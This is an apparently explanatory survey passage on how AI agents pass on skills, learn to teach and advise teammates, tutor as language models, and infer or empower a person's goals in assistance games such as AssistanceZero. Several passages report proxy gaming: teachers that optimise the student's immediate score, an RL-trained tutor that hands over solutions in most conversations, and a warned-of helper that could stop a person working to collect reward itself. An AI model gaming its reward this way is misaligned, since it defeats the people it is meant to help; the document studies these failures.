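The method also needs a competent expert from the start, and for most tasks nobody can script one. Instead, each generation of agents could demonstrate for the next. If every generation keeps what the last one knew and adds something, skill accumulates, as it does in human culture.

Cook and colleagues tested this in 2024 against a demanding standard, under which a chain of generations counts as accumulating only if it ends up better than a single agent with the same total experience. They replaced Goal Cycle with Goal Sequence because an agent that has found the cycle can only repeat it, so its successors have little to improve. In Goal Sequence the order of the goals never repeats, so a later generation can always get further.

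In one version, the weights stay fixed and each agent has four trials in a new world. The chance that it sees its predecessor at any step falls from 1 in the first trial to ⅔, ⅓ and then 0, so it does the last trial alone. The researchers then pick the agent that did best in the final trial, restore its memory to what it held when that trial began, and use it as the demonstrator for the next generation. Chains of these agents beat single agents in Goal Sequence, in the digit-guessing game, and in a search for short routes between cities whose positions the agents couldn't fully observe. In the digit game, they also outperformed the imperfect oracles that had demonstrated during training. In Goal Sequence, scores usually fell in the last trial or two, so the agents still depended somewhat on their predecessors.

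In the other version, a generation is a whole training run that starts from random weights. In the digit game, agents that had learned beside one earlier generation outperformed an agent that had trained continuously for the length of five generations. Some of that advantage comes from starting afresh, because networks that train for a long time tend to settle too early on what they learned first. Resetting a few layers of a single agent's network also improved its score. Combining resets with demonstrations worked better than either alone, so the predecessors also contributed. The gains didn't continue indefinitely, and in the route-finding task most of them came in the first two generations.

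### Handing down advice in words

An agent that teaches only by example can pass on only what its successor sees it do. Written advice can state a rule directly, including a rule about what to avoid. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that learns unfamiliar video games from a mixture of advice and its own play. It maintains 20 candidate rulebooks, written as small programs, and weighs each rulebook T by

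P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

where E is what has happened in the game so far and L is the advice. P(T) favours simple rulebooks. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that a player who believed T would have written that advice. "Avoid yellow", for example, counts in favour of rulebooks in which yellow kills the player. The same language model turns the agent's best rulebook into advice for others. People who received this advice learned faster than people who had none.

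In a test of ten games, ten agents played in succession with two lives each, and each left a message for the next. Scores rose over the generations in eight games, and the first generation had already mastered the other two. Progress sometimes reversed. One game had two workable strategies, and a message that described only one could steer later agents away from the other. False advice had a similar effect. In another game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. Other players touched green about five times on average in their first three episodes, but the person and the agent who received the warning avoided it in theirs, and so gathered no evidence that the warning was false.

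Colas and colleagues compared later generations with the first, an easier standard than the one Cook and colleagues set. The chain had 20 lives in total, whereas a single agent of the same kind typically solved all ten games within ten lives. The experiment therefore shows that partial knowledge can survive and grow as it passes between short-lived agents, but not that a chain outperforms one agent that lives longer.

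Agents can pass on languages as well as advice about a task. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents built on language models invented new languages, though this required fairly strong models. New agents could learn some of these languages, even if they couldn't invent one themselves. *GlossoGen* describes this as a sign that current models have the ingredients of cumulative culture. For culture to accumulate, new agents would also have to improve on what they learned.

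### When everyone can copy

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, returned to the stricter comparison with agents that learn from their peers. Each agent is a language model that pursues its own reward. It can search for a better method, copy a peer's, or work on the task, and all three use tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The researchers count the tokens that all the agents use, so a group gets no credit merely for searching in parallel.

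In the first experiment, ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. A simple hand-written rule for when to explore and whom to observe earned more with access to peers than without, which shows that the peers had useful information. Three small language models instead earned 30 to 52 percent less reward per token when they could observe others, although only the largest of these drops was statistically clear.

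For the model with the largest drop, a copied option was better than anything the agent had found for itself in 93 percent of comparable cases, but its agents stopped looking for better options once good ones were visible. Another model used so many tokens deliberating that it ran out before acting in about a fifth of rounds. The researchers corrected each fault, by reserving tokens for acting or by forcing some independent search, and still found no reliable advantage over agents that worked alone.

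In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised skill files, which are instructions a model reads before attempting a task. The task was to answer questions while obeying several constraints at once. The model GLM-5.3-Flash improved sooner when it could copy its peers, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. When GPT-OSS-120B could copy its peers, it used a third fewer tokens while learning but became no more accurate. At equal cost, the two models scored 0.98 and 0.14 percentage points higher with access to peers than alone, and both differences were within the margin of error.

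Agents copied skills, revised them and passed them on, so one agent's discovery became another's starting point. This sharing also reduced variety. By the end of a GPT-OSS run, the skills of all five agents usually descended from a single early revision, whereas five agents working alone kept almost five separate lines of descent.

Timing also mattered. GLM agents given exactly four chances to observe a peer finished 2.4 points more accurate when those chances were spread over the whole run than when they all came in the first ten rounds. Early on, many of the files that agents copied were still the one they had all started with. Simple rules for when to copy, including one that decided at random, came close to the accuracy of a standard program for improving skill files without peers, and used about a quarter of the learning tokens. Part of that saving came from skipping the tests that each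 new revision requires. These experiments used inexpensive models of middling ability, and stronger models may be better at judging when a peer is worth copying.

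## Learning when and what to teach a teammate

The experts in the earlier experiments mostly behaved the same way whether or not a novice was watching, so they didn't teach by the biologists' definition, which requires a teacher to change its behaviour for a novice. Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, don't require the teacher to know what the pupil thinks, or even to notice its progress, because natural selection could favour guidance without either.

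Some ants appear to meet this definition. A *Temnothorax albipennis* worker that has found food may lead a nest-mate there, running ahead only after the follower has tapped it with its antennae. *Lessons from animal teaching* (Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues, 2008) reports that the leader takes four times as long to reach the food as it otherwise would, while the follower finds it sooner than by searching alone. The leader sometimes carries the nest-mate instead, which is faster, but a carried ant usually travels upside down and facing backwards, and almost certainly doesn't learn the route.

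Reinforcement learning rarely produces behaviour like the leader's. An agent that stops to teach loses reward straight away, while any benefit comes later and through the student. Even if the two share a reward, many other actions will have affected it by then.

Suppose two delivery robots share their reward. One, the student, earns 4 per trip by taking the stairs. Its first lift ride would earn only 1 because it would have to search for the right button, but every later ride would earn 10. The student uses Q-learning with a learning rate (α) of 0.5, and each trip is a separate episode. It values the stairs at 4 and the untried lift at 0, so it never takes the lift on its own. Its teammate knows about the lift, but each piece of advice takes time and reduces the team's reward by 1.

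Without advice, the student earns 40 over ten trips. If the teammate recommends the lift once, the student earns 1 instead of 4 on that trip, raises its estimate for the lift to only 0.5, and goes back to the stairs. The team ends up with 36 after subtracting the penalty for advice. If the teammate recommends the lift a second time, the estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.25. The student now prefers the lift, and the team ends up with 89 after the penalties. A teacher that maximized only the student's next reward would never make the first recommendation, and stopping after one leaves the team worse off than giving no advice.

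### Learning to advise

In action advising, a teacher tells a student which action to take next. In most early systems, an expert teacher recommended its own best action, and a hand-written rule determined when it did so. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced LeCTR, an algorithm in which agents learn both when to advise and what to advise. It trains two agents that are still learning the task themselves, and each can be a student and a teacher at the same time.

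Each agent has three policies. Its task policy chooses moves in the game. Its student policy decides whether to ask a teammate for advice, based on what the agent observes and how highly it values each available move. If it asks, the teammate's teacher policy receives the same observation and values, along with the values the teammate would assign in that position. The teacher policy then recommends one of the student's moves or gives no advice. The student makes the recommended move and updates its task policy from the experience.

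Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn the game from scratch while advising each other with their current student and teacher policies. In the second, the algorithm updates those advising policies according to how much the advice seems to have helped. The agents then start the game afresh with the updated policies, and the cycle repeats, so each round of training for the advising policies includes a full run of learning the game.

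### What to reward a teacher for

A teacher rewarded for the score its student earns by following advice may not help the student learn. Omidshafiei and colleagues tried this reward in a small game in which two agents each choose between two actions, five times in a row. Scores rose as the teachers improved, but the students did poorly when they later played without advice, because the teachers had learned to recommend the best action every time and never suggested exploring others.

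The researchers then compared six rewards meant to reflect the student's learning, using the same repeated game and two navigation games, Hallway and Room. In Hallway, the agents move along 17 squares, see only their own positions, and earn 1 if they reach opposite goals. Room has the same rules on a 17-by-5 grid. The table gives the final scores.

| What the teacher's reward measures | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
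|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Rise in the team's expected score | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| How much better the teacher rates the best move than the student's intended one | 4.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Fall in the student's prediction error | 3.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Fall in the student's training loss | 3.88 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Size of the update to the student's policy | 4.41 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
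| Whether the student's own value estimate exceeds a threshold | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

All six rewards beat no teaching in the repeated game, but in Hallway five of them led to lower average scores than no teaching. The rise in expected score fluctuates with the agents' starting policies, and measuring it requires extra games after every piece of advice, though it seems the most direct measure of learning. Omidshafiei and colleagues suspect that the threshold works best because a yes-or-no reward filters out noise.

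With a threshold of 5 in the lift example, the teacher would earn nothing after the student's first ride and 1 after the second, so it would gain by completing the lesson. Crossing the threshold is still a proxy for learning, because a student that overestimated its prospects would earn its teacher the same reward as one that had really improved.

Students taught under the threshold reward also learned faster. The area under the learning curve, which adds up performance over training, rose from 36 to 71 in Hallway and from 22 to 79 in Room. Students received no advice while their performance was measured, so these figures reflect what they could do alone. The figures don't include the earlier rounds of learning used to train the teachers.

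### When teammates need different actions

An agent's own best action is good advice only if its teammate should take the same action. In Hallway, such advice would send both agents towards the same goal. LeCTR's agents instead learned to recommend opposite directions to each other, along with some exploratory moves. In the repeated game, several rule-based methods that used expert teachers scored 0.45, while agents without any teaching reached 2.75.

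The problem is worse when the agents have different controls. One version of Room rotated one agent's controls, so the command that moved that agent up moved its teammate left. The two best rule-based methods worked well with identical controls, but with any rotation the area under their learning curve fell to zero. LeCTR did best at every rotation, because its teachers learn which of the student's own commands to recommend.

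LeCTR's agents also learned when not to advise. Both gave advice when it carried no penalty, but when each piece carried a penalty of 0.5, one agent did most of the advising. The advising policies also carried over to related tasks. When the researchers held these policies fixed and rotated the Room task, the area under the learning curve was 68 with advice and 24 without.

### Advising sub-goals

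LeCTR's students stored their values in tables or coarse grids and updated them after every move, so the algorithm could link each change to the latest advice. But a deep network usually learns from batches of stored experience, which mix the effects of new and old advice, so the teacher gets credit or blame for the wrong recommendations.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* by testing each lesson on a copy of the student. After an episode with advice, their algorithm copies both agents' task policies and trains the copies on that episode alone. The copies then practise without advice, and their total score becomes the teacher's reward. The failed version of LeCTR also rewarded the teacher with a score, but here the students achieve it by themselves after the lesson.

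Their agents also give higher-level advice. Each agent has a manager policy that sets a sub-goal every few steps and a worker policy that carries it out. The teacher recommends sub-goals, and the student's worker policy chooses the individual movements. This suits tasks with a long delay before any reward, such as pushing a box that moves only when both agents push it. In the harder of two such tasks, one agent had learned to move a light box to the left and the other to move a box three times as heavy to the right, so each had something to teach the other.

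In the one-box task, the area under the learning curve was 148 for agents with neither managers nor teaching, 427 with managers alone, and 458 with managers and teaching. The figures for two boxes were 1,833, 4,288 and 5,032. Most of the improvement therefore came from dividing each agent into a manager and a worker. Final performance on one box was almost the same with or without teaching. When the researchers gave LeCTR similar deep, hierarchical students, it scored 265 on one box and 2,820 on two, worse than the same agents without teaching. Its teachers may have been receiving credit for the wrong advice.

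A teacher trained on some students could also help others it had not trained with. New students that already knew how to push the box in a different direction reached 400 with its advice and 369 without it. Training the teacher still takes a lot of practice, because if students need 500 episodes to learn a task, the teacher has to learn how its advice affects their learning over all 500.

### Reasons and trust

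A student that receives a recommended move may not know when the move applies. Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore attach a reason to each piece of advice. They convert an expert's network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, and the teacher sends the tests along with the action. The student can then reuse the advice wherever the same tests hold, and reject advice that depends on a feature missing from its own environment. The teacher still follows hand-written rules for when to give advice.

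A student with several possible teachers also has to decide which to follow. *Trust-Based Social Learning for Communication (TSLEC) Protocol Evolution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weinberg, 2025) studies four small Q-learning agents that negotiate over books, hats, balls, pens and keys. An agent that beats its own recent average passes its two most successful strategies to the others. Each learner keeps a trust score for every peer, starting at 0.5. The score rises by 0.1 when the peer earns more than the learner's own recent average and otherwise falls by 0.05. When trust exceeds 0.7, the learner usually adopts the strategy of the peer it trusts most.

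With teaching, the agents needed an average of 52.3 episodes to come within 10 percent of their final performance, compared with 68.7 without it. The final rewards were close, at 12.8 and 12.3. Switching off changes in the agents' goals left the final reward identical to three decimal places, which casts some doubt on the figures. Also, the trust score, like the blue colour of successful agents in Goal Cycle, measures how well a peer performs rather than whether its lessons help. Even so, learners improved by 1.82 after lessons from highly trusted peers, compared with 0.31 after lessons from peers they trusted little. The agents did not learn whether to teach, but followed a rule that Weinberg wrote and received no reward for doing so.

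### Language models as teachers

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to teach by rewarding them for what a student model can then do. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, work from the observation that a teacher doesn't need to discover the answer. Their teacher, a model with 7 billion parameters developed at Sakana AI, receives both a problem and its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. A second model acts as the student, and its weights stay fixed while the teacher trains. The teacher's reward is

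r = r_solution − λ r_gap

The first term is high when the student, after reading the explanation, assigns high probability to every part of the correct solution. On its own, this term would reward a teacher for repeating the solution. The second term therefore compares the probability the teacher assigns to each next word of the explanation, having seen the solution, with the probability the student assigns, having seen only the question. If a step makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer, the two probabilities differ widely and the reward falls.

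Cetin and colleagues then trained new students on about 17,000 of these explanations and compared them with students trained on the same problems but with edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 49.5 percent across two mathematics tests and a science test with the small teacher's explanations, and 46.6 percent with R1's. A 32-billion-parameter student averaged 73.2 and 71.5 percent. These gaps are small, and one of the tests has only 30 problems, but the gaps were wider when students trained on 1,000 explanations.

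The researchers also checked whether the reward tracks how well students learn. Before training the teacher with reinforcement learning, they had it write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked these by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations performed better, with a correlation above 0.89.

Other designs reward the teacher for how well the student performs with help. In *WST* (2025), a teacher model writes instructions for a student model and earns a positive reward only if the student does better than it did unaided. The reward does not depend on how well the student performs once the instructions are removed. *UCO* (2025) instead tracks how confident a fixed student model becomes in correct reasoning over a conversation, and adds a second reward for scaffolding, or support suited to the student's level.

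Tutoring raises the same difficulty as LeCTR's first reward. If a student model retakes the problem it has just discussed, with the conversation still in view, the tutor can earn the most by stating the answer. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, therefore test the student on a variant of the problem and hide everything the tutor said. Only the student's own contributions remain visible. If p_pre is the student's success rate on the variant before the conversation and p_post its rate afterwards, the learning gain is

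Δ = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre)

when the student improves. A student that goes from 40 to 55 percent therefore gains 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement.

This stricter test didn't stop the tutor from giving away solutions. A tutor with 4 billion parameters gave them away in 61 percent of conversations when learning gain was its main reward. When the researchers added a penalty for handing over the solution or saying anything false, the share fell to 31 percent, while the gain barely moved, from 0.23 to 0.25. The student did about as well on the variant whether it had worked out the solution or copied it, so the learning-gain reward didn't discourage the tutor from giving solutions away. The researchers trained each version of the tutor only once, so small differences between versions are unreliable.

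Training also led the largest tutor to ask students to justify their reasoning more often, in 21.8 percent of its moves, up from 9.0 percent, although it was not explicitly rewarded for this. The tutor also stopped assigning independent work. The benefits of gradually withdrawing support appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one. Adult meerkats, by contrast, withdraw support as their pups grow.

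In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor to adapt to different students. They used one small student model but placed filters between it and the tutor. One filter blocks any message that reveals the final answer. Another blocks messages that don't match the student's hidden preference, such as wanting a mistake diagnosed or one step demonstrated. The tutor then receives a scripted reply explaining what was wrong with the message. The tutor's reward is the student's accuracy after tutoring minus the student's accuracy without it.

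The student solved 36 percent of the problems alone and 48.6 percent with an untrained tutor. Training the tutor on students without preferences raised this to 52.0 percent, and training it on four kinds of student raised it to 69.0 percent. On three kinds of student not used in training, accuracy rose from 47.9 to 65.1 percent. The tutor can adapt to these students more easily than to people, because their scripted replies can include outright statements of what they want. In the final test, the student is also tested on the problem just discussed, with the accepted part of the conversation still in view, so the test measures success with help more than lasting learning.

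### Do these systems teach?

LeCTR and its hierarchical successor meet the condition about learning, since their students learned faster and kept the skill when the advice stopped. It is less clear whether the teachers respond to a student's ignorance. Biologists tested meerkats by playing the begging calls of older pups to groups with young ones. The adults brought live prey that the pups couldn't handle, which showed that they were responding to the calls instead of judging each pup's skill. An experimenter could test a LeCTR teacher the same way, by showing it a beginner's values when its student is an expert.

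The teachers' specially designed reward complicates the condition about cost, but Hoppitt and colleagues think that condition mainly serves to rule out behaviour that has some other purpose. They define teaching as behaviour adapted to pass on knowledge, and animal teachers also benefit from it in the end. Adult meerkats, for example, put less effort into feeding pups that become independent sooner, and more of their relatives survive. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a prediction that teaching evolves when a skill is valuable and hard to acquire and the pupil is a close relative.

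LeCTR's agents do teach, if we treat the designer's reward as equivalent to natural selection. But their teaching didn't emerge from the task reward, which had produced teachers that simply told students the best move. None of these experiments tests whether the agents intend to teach, which many psychologists consider necessary for teaching.

The language-model teachers are harder to classify. Cetin and colleagues' teacher produced lasting changes in its students, but its only job is to explain, so nobody can observe it changing its behaviour for a novice. Macina's and Xu's tutors respond to a student turn by turn, but the student's weights never change, so it loses whatever it gained when the conversation ends. When Xu and colleagues asked human teachers to compare responses, the teachers preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one in 79.6 percent of cases. Neither Macina's group nor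 Xu's measured how much human pupils learned.

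## Helping a person build when the goal is hidden

A tutor usually knows the answer its student is looking for, but a helper often has to work out what the other person wants. Very young children can do this. In 2006, the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had adults drop objects out of reach, or struggle with an obstacle, while 18-month-olds watched. Most of the children helped with at least one task without praise or reward, according to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*. Other experiments found the same kind of help at 14 months. Children don't seem to need a reward for helping, as Warneken and colleagues found with the snatched pen, and in another study rewards made toddlers less helpful.

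The children in the 2006 study also helped more when the adult wanted to achieve something than when he showed no interest in it. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* points out that they may have noticed either that the adult needed help or merely that he was interested. In both cases, the child has to infer a goal from the adult's behaviour. An artificial agent needs an objective that makes inferring goals worthwhile.

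### A reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such an objective, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step both choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Together they try to maximize the expected return:

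E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H, a_R; θ)]

A robot can share a person's reward without adopting that person's tastes. For example, if it sees its owner reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for the owner rather than seek coffee for itself.

The reward encourages both teaching and learning, though it doesn't explicitly include either. The robot and the person both earn more if the robot guesses θ correctly, so the robot has a reason to watch, ask or wait, and the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal θ, even if this sacrifices some reward.

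Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that θ is above one half, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, the robot infers that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The combined value rises from 47.84 to 51.

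Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer a reward from behaviour, assumes that people act as if no robot were watching. In an assistance game, acting that way is generally not the person's best policy. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a faster way to solve such games and applied it to larger ones. In the solutions, the person taught through their actions and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching, which earned the person more reward.

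Such teaching works only if the robot interprets it correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a move reveals depends on the person's whole policy. In its running example, a person builds one of two Tetris shapes and can place the next block to the side or on top. A move to the side is stronger evidence of the shape if the person is trying to signal it than if they would often start that way whichever shape they were building.

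The solved games also assume that the two players settle their policies in advance. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead let the players learn over T rounds. They compare the players' total reward with what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which real people may not do.

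### When to act and when to watch

Suppose a person is building a wall, and a helper believes with probability p that a block belongs in a certain gap. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so placing it is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. Doing nothing is worth 0. If these are the only options, the helper should place the block only when p is above one half.

The helper can also watch the person's next move before deciding. Suppose p, the probability that the gap needs filling, is 0.6, so that acting now is worth 0.2 on average. Suppose also that the person will next put a block beside the gap with probability 0.9 if the gap needs filling, and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the helper sees that block, p rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or about 0.82, and the helper should fill the gap. If the helper doesn't see it, p falls to about 0.18 and the helper should leave the gap alone. Watching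 first is worth 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42 on average, which is 0.22 more than acting at once, so the helper should watch unless the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.22.

If p starts at 0.9, acting now is worth 0.8. After watching, p becomes either 0.96 or 0.56, and the helper fills the gap in both cases. Watching is also worth 0.8 before any penalty for delay, because an observation that can't change what the helper does adds no value.

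*MindZero* (2026) describes two risks in a game where a helper must work out which two coloured blocks a person wants to put together. If the helper infers the goal late, the person may have little left to do or may already have finished. Committing to the wrong goal early can be even worse, because the helper works towards it and then has to change course.

### Building a house in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It imitates Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each position holds air or one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move, place or break a block, or do nothing, and they have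 an unlimited supply of blocks.

The reward is the reduction in the number of blocks that the players still have to place or break to finish the house, so a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, whichever player takes it. People built the houses for an earlier study, and the researchers kept some out of training for the tests. A helper can dig out a foundation with very little knowledge of the plan, but it needs much more to add the final decorations.

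Laidlaw and colleagues first trained helpers with PPO, the algorithm used to train the Goal Cycle novices. They tested each helper with a simulated person, and also tested the simulated person alone.

| Helper | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
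| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO has to learn from a very noisy signal. The shared reward depends on the person's actions as well as the helper's, and even a sensible guess with a 0.6 probability of being right (p = 0.6) loses a point four times in ten. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing or breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the helper learns to build almost nothing. The novices in Goal Cycle stopped after one goal for much the same reason.

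The best version of PPO had an auxiliary loss that encouraged it to place correct blocks, and it received a reward only for its own actions, which made the signal less noisy. But with this reward the task is no longer an assistance game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous, because a helper could get more reward by stopping the person from working and then doing the work itself. They also tried an auxiliary loss that trained the network to predict the house. Although prediction had helped in Goal Cycle, no version of PPO with this loss built more than 2.8 percent of the house. Predicting the goal apparently didn't help much while PPO still had to learn from noisy rewards how to use the prediction.

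### Planning with a guess about the goal

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and focuses on the promising ones. The rules of chess are enough to calculate the result of any move, but the result of a helper's action also depends on what the person will do next and which blocks belong in the building, and both are unknown.

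The network in AssistanceZero therefore predicts both. From the history of the game so far, it produces four outputs:

- how promising each of the helper's actions looks
- how much reward is still to come
- how likely each kind of block is at each position in the finished house
- what the person will probably do next

In each simulated step, the search picks an action for the helper, favouring those that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. It then draws an action for the person from the network's predictions. Finally, it estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses:

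R̂(h, a_H, a_R) = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) p̂(θ | h′)

The sum is over all values of θ, h is the history before the two actions, h′ is the history after them and p̂ is the network's prediction. When the helper places a single block, that block contributes 2p − 1 to this reward on average, as in the wall example. The simulation continues until it reaches a new history, where the network estimates the remaining reward. The search uses the result to update its estimate for each action along the way. Because the network updates its prediction of the house after each simulated move by the person, the search can compare building now with waiting to see more of the person's moves.

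During training, the network learns to choose the actions that the search favoured. It also learns to predict the rewards that followed, the person's moves and the house the person is building. Every move provides feedback on these predictions, even when the reward is noisy. After training, the helper works without seeing the plan.

The trained helper did just as well when the researchers switched off the search and used only the network, so the search was useful only during training. The helper also needed memory, because it can't infer much about the house from the person's moves if it can't remember them. In a smaller test, a version without memory built −0.6 percent of the house, meaning that its mistakes outweighed its correct blocks, while the full system built 25.2 percent.

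### A realistic person to practise with

Training requires far more games than real people could play, so the helper practises with a simulated person. To create one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half of them, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers then tried three kinds of model.

Models that only maximized reward built too fast, finishing 96 to 97 percent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 percent for people. The best model trained to imitate the recorded actions predicted each next move well, but its small errors accumulated, and after 20 minutes it had finished only 71 percent, compared with 95 percent for people. The third kind, piKL, uses an imitation model to suggest likely actions and tree search to choose among them. It built at close to the human pace, finishing 44 percent in five minutes and 91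 percent in 20.

Helpers trained with piKL models did best across all the simulated people, and those trained with reward-maximizing models did worst. A helper that has practised only with a near-perfect builder presumably misreads an ordinary builder's pauses and mistakes.

Using piKL to simulate the person, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two helpers based on imitation. One predicted what a person would do next and did it when it was confident, like software that completes code. The other was trained further on the experienced player's actions. Each saved the person four or five actions out of 245 and built less than 3 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero saved 66 actions and built 26 percent. The researchers didn't compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses, because single moves in this game are hard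 to rate.

### Building with real people

Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the second imitation helper, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. They rated the imitation helper 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human player 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

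Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. It had learned to use actions like this as evidence about the person's plan, without anyone programming a rule about corrections.

The study was small, and the plan never changed. Outside such a game, people refine their goals as they work. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that users express in ordinary language and revise along the way. According to the paper, language-model agents often make confident assumptions early in a conversation and don't recover from them. The paper's agent keeps an explicit list of hypotheses about the user's goals and updates it as the conversation continues. In three kinds of task, this matched users'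 preferences better than relying on the conversation alone.

A language-model assistant can also ask a question, which interrupts the user but may spare the assistant a lot of watching. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the reasoning from the wall example to the choice of whether to ask. The assistant lists several things the user might mean, predicts how the user would answer a question in each case, and estimates how much the answer would improve what it does next. It then subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer the question, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

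When planning household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant also did better than one that always asked. In another test, users could easily correct the assistant's answers, and it often calculated that asking first had no advantage because a correction would provide the information anyway. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly and asked fewer questions as they reasoned more. A language model played the user in all these tests, and real users may be less patient or less clear.

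### Helping without guessing the goal

A helper may not need to know the goal at all. Opening a door or clearing a path is useful to people with very different plans. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, built a helper that tries to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible. One of their measures of choice is the entropy of where the leader might be after n steps:

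EC = −Σ P(s) log P(s)

where P(s) is the probability that the leader will be in state s. If the leader is equally likely to end up in any of four rooms, the entropy is 2 bits, taking logarithms to base 2. If someone locks two of the rooms and the leader is equally likely to be in either of the others, it falls to 1 bit. The helper maximizes the discounted sum of the leader's choice over time.

In one small test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, although it received no reward for the apple and didn't know that the leader wanted it. In another test, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because a leader inside the corridor has few places to go, but a helper that looked further ahead didn't.

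In a harder task, the leader could collect apples only with a partner's help. A helper rewarded for giving the leader more choice did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's choice protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest they did better because the leader's choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward mostly changes when a pursuer catches it. For these harder tasks, they used a simpler measure of choice that considers only the leader's next move.

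Variety is not the same as control. If a strong wind blows someone around at random, they may end up in many different places without having chosen any of them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore maximize the person's effective empowerment:

E[Σₜ γᵗ I(a_H; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here s⁺ is a future state and I is mutual information, which measures how much the person's current action reveals about that future state. If a person turns left or right with equal probability, the action carries 1 bit of information about the room they reach when the two paths lead to different rooms, and none when both lead to the same room. The method estimates this by learning to predict future states with and without knowledge of the person's action, and rewards the helper for the difference.

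Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a simulated person trained on human play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with the empowering helper, 69.3 with a helper that acted at random, and 39.2 with one that inferred the person's reward. In the two other kitchens, the reward-inferring helper did about as well as the random one, and the empowering helper did better than both. Inferring a reward badly can therefore be worse than acting at random, but these results don't show how a stronger method such as AssistanceZero would compare.

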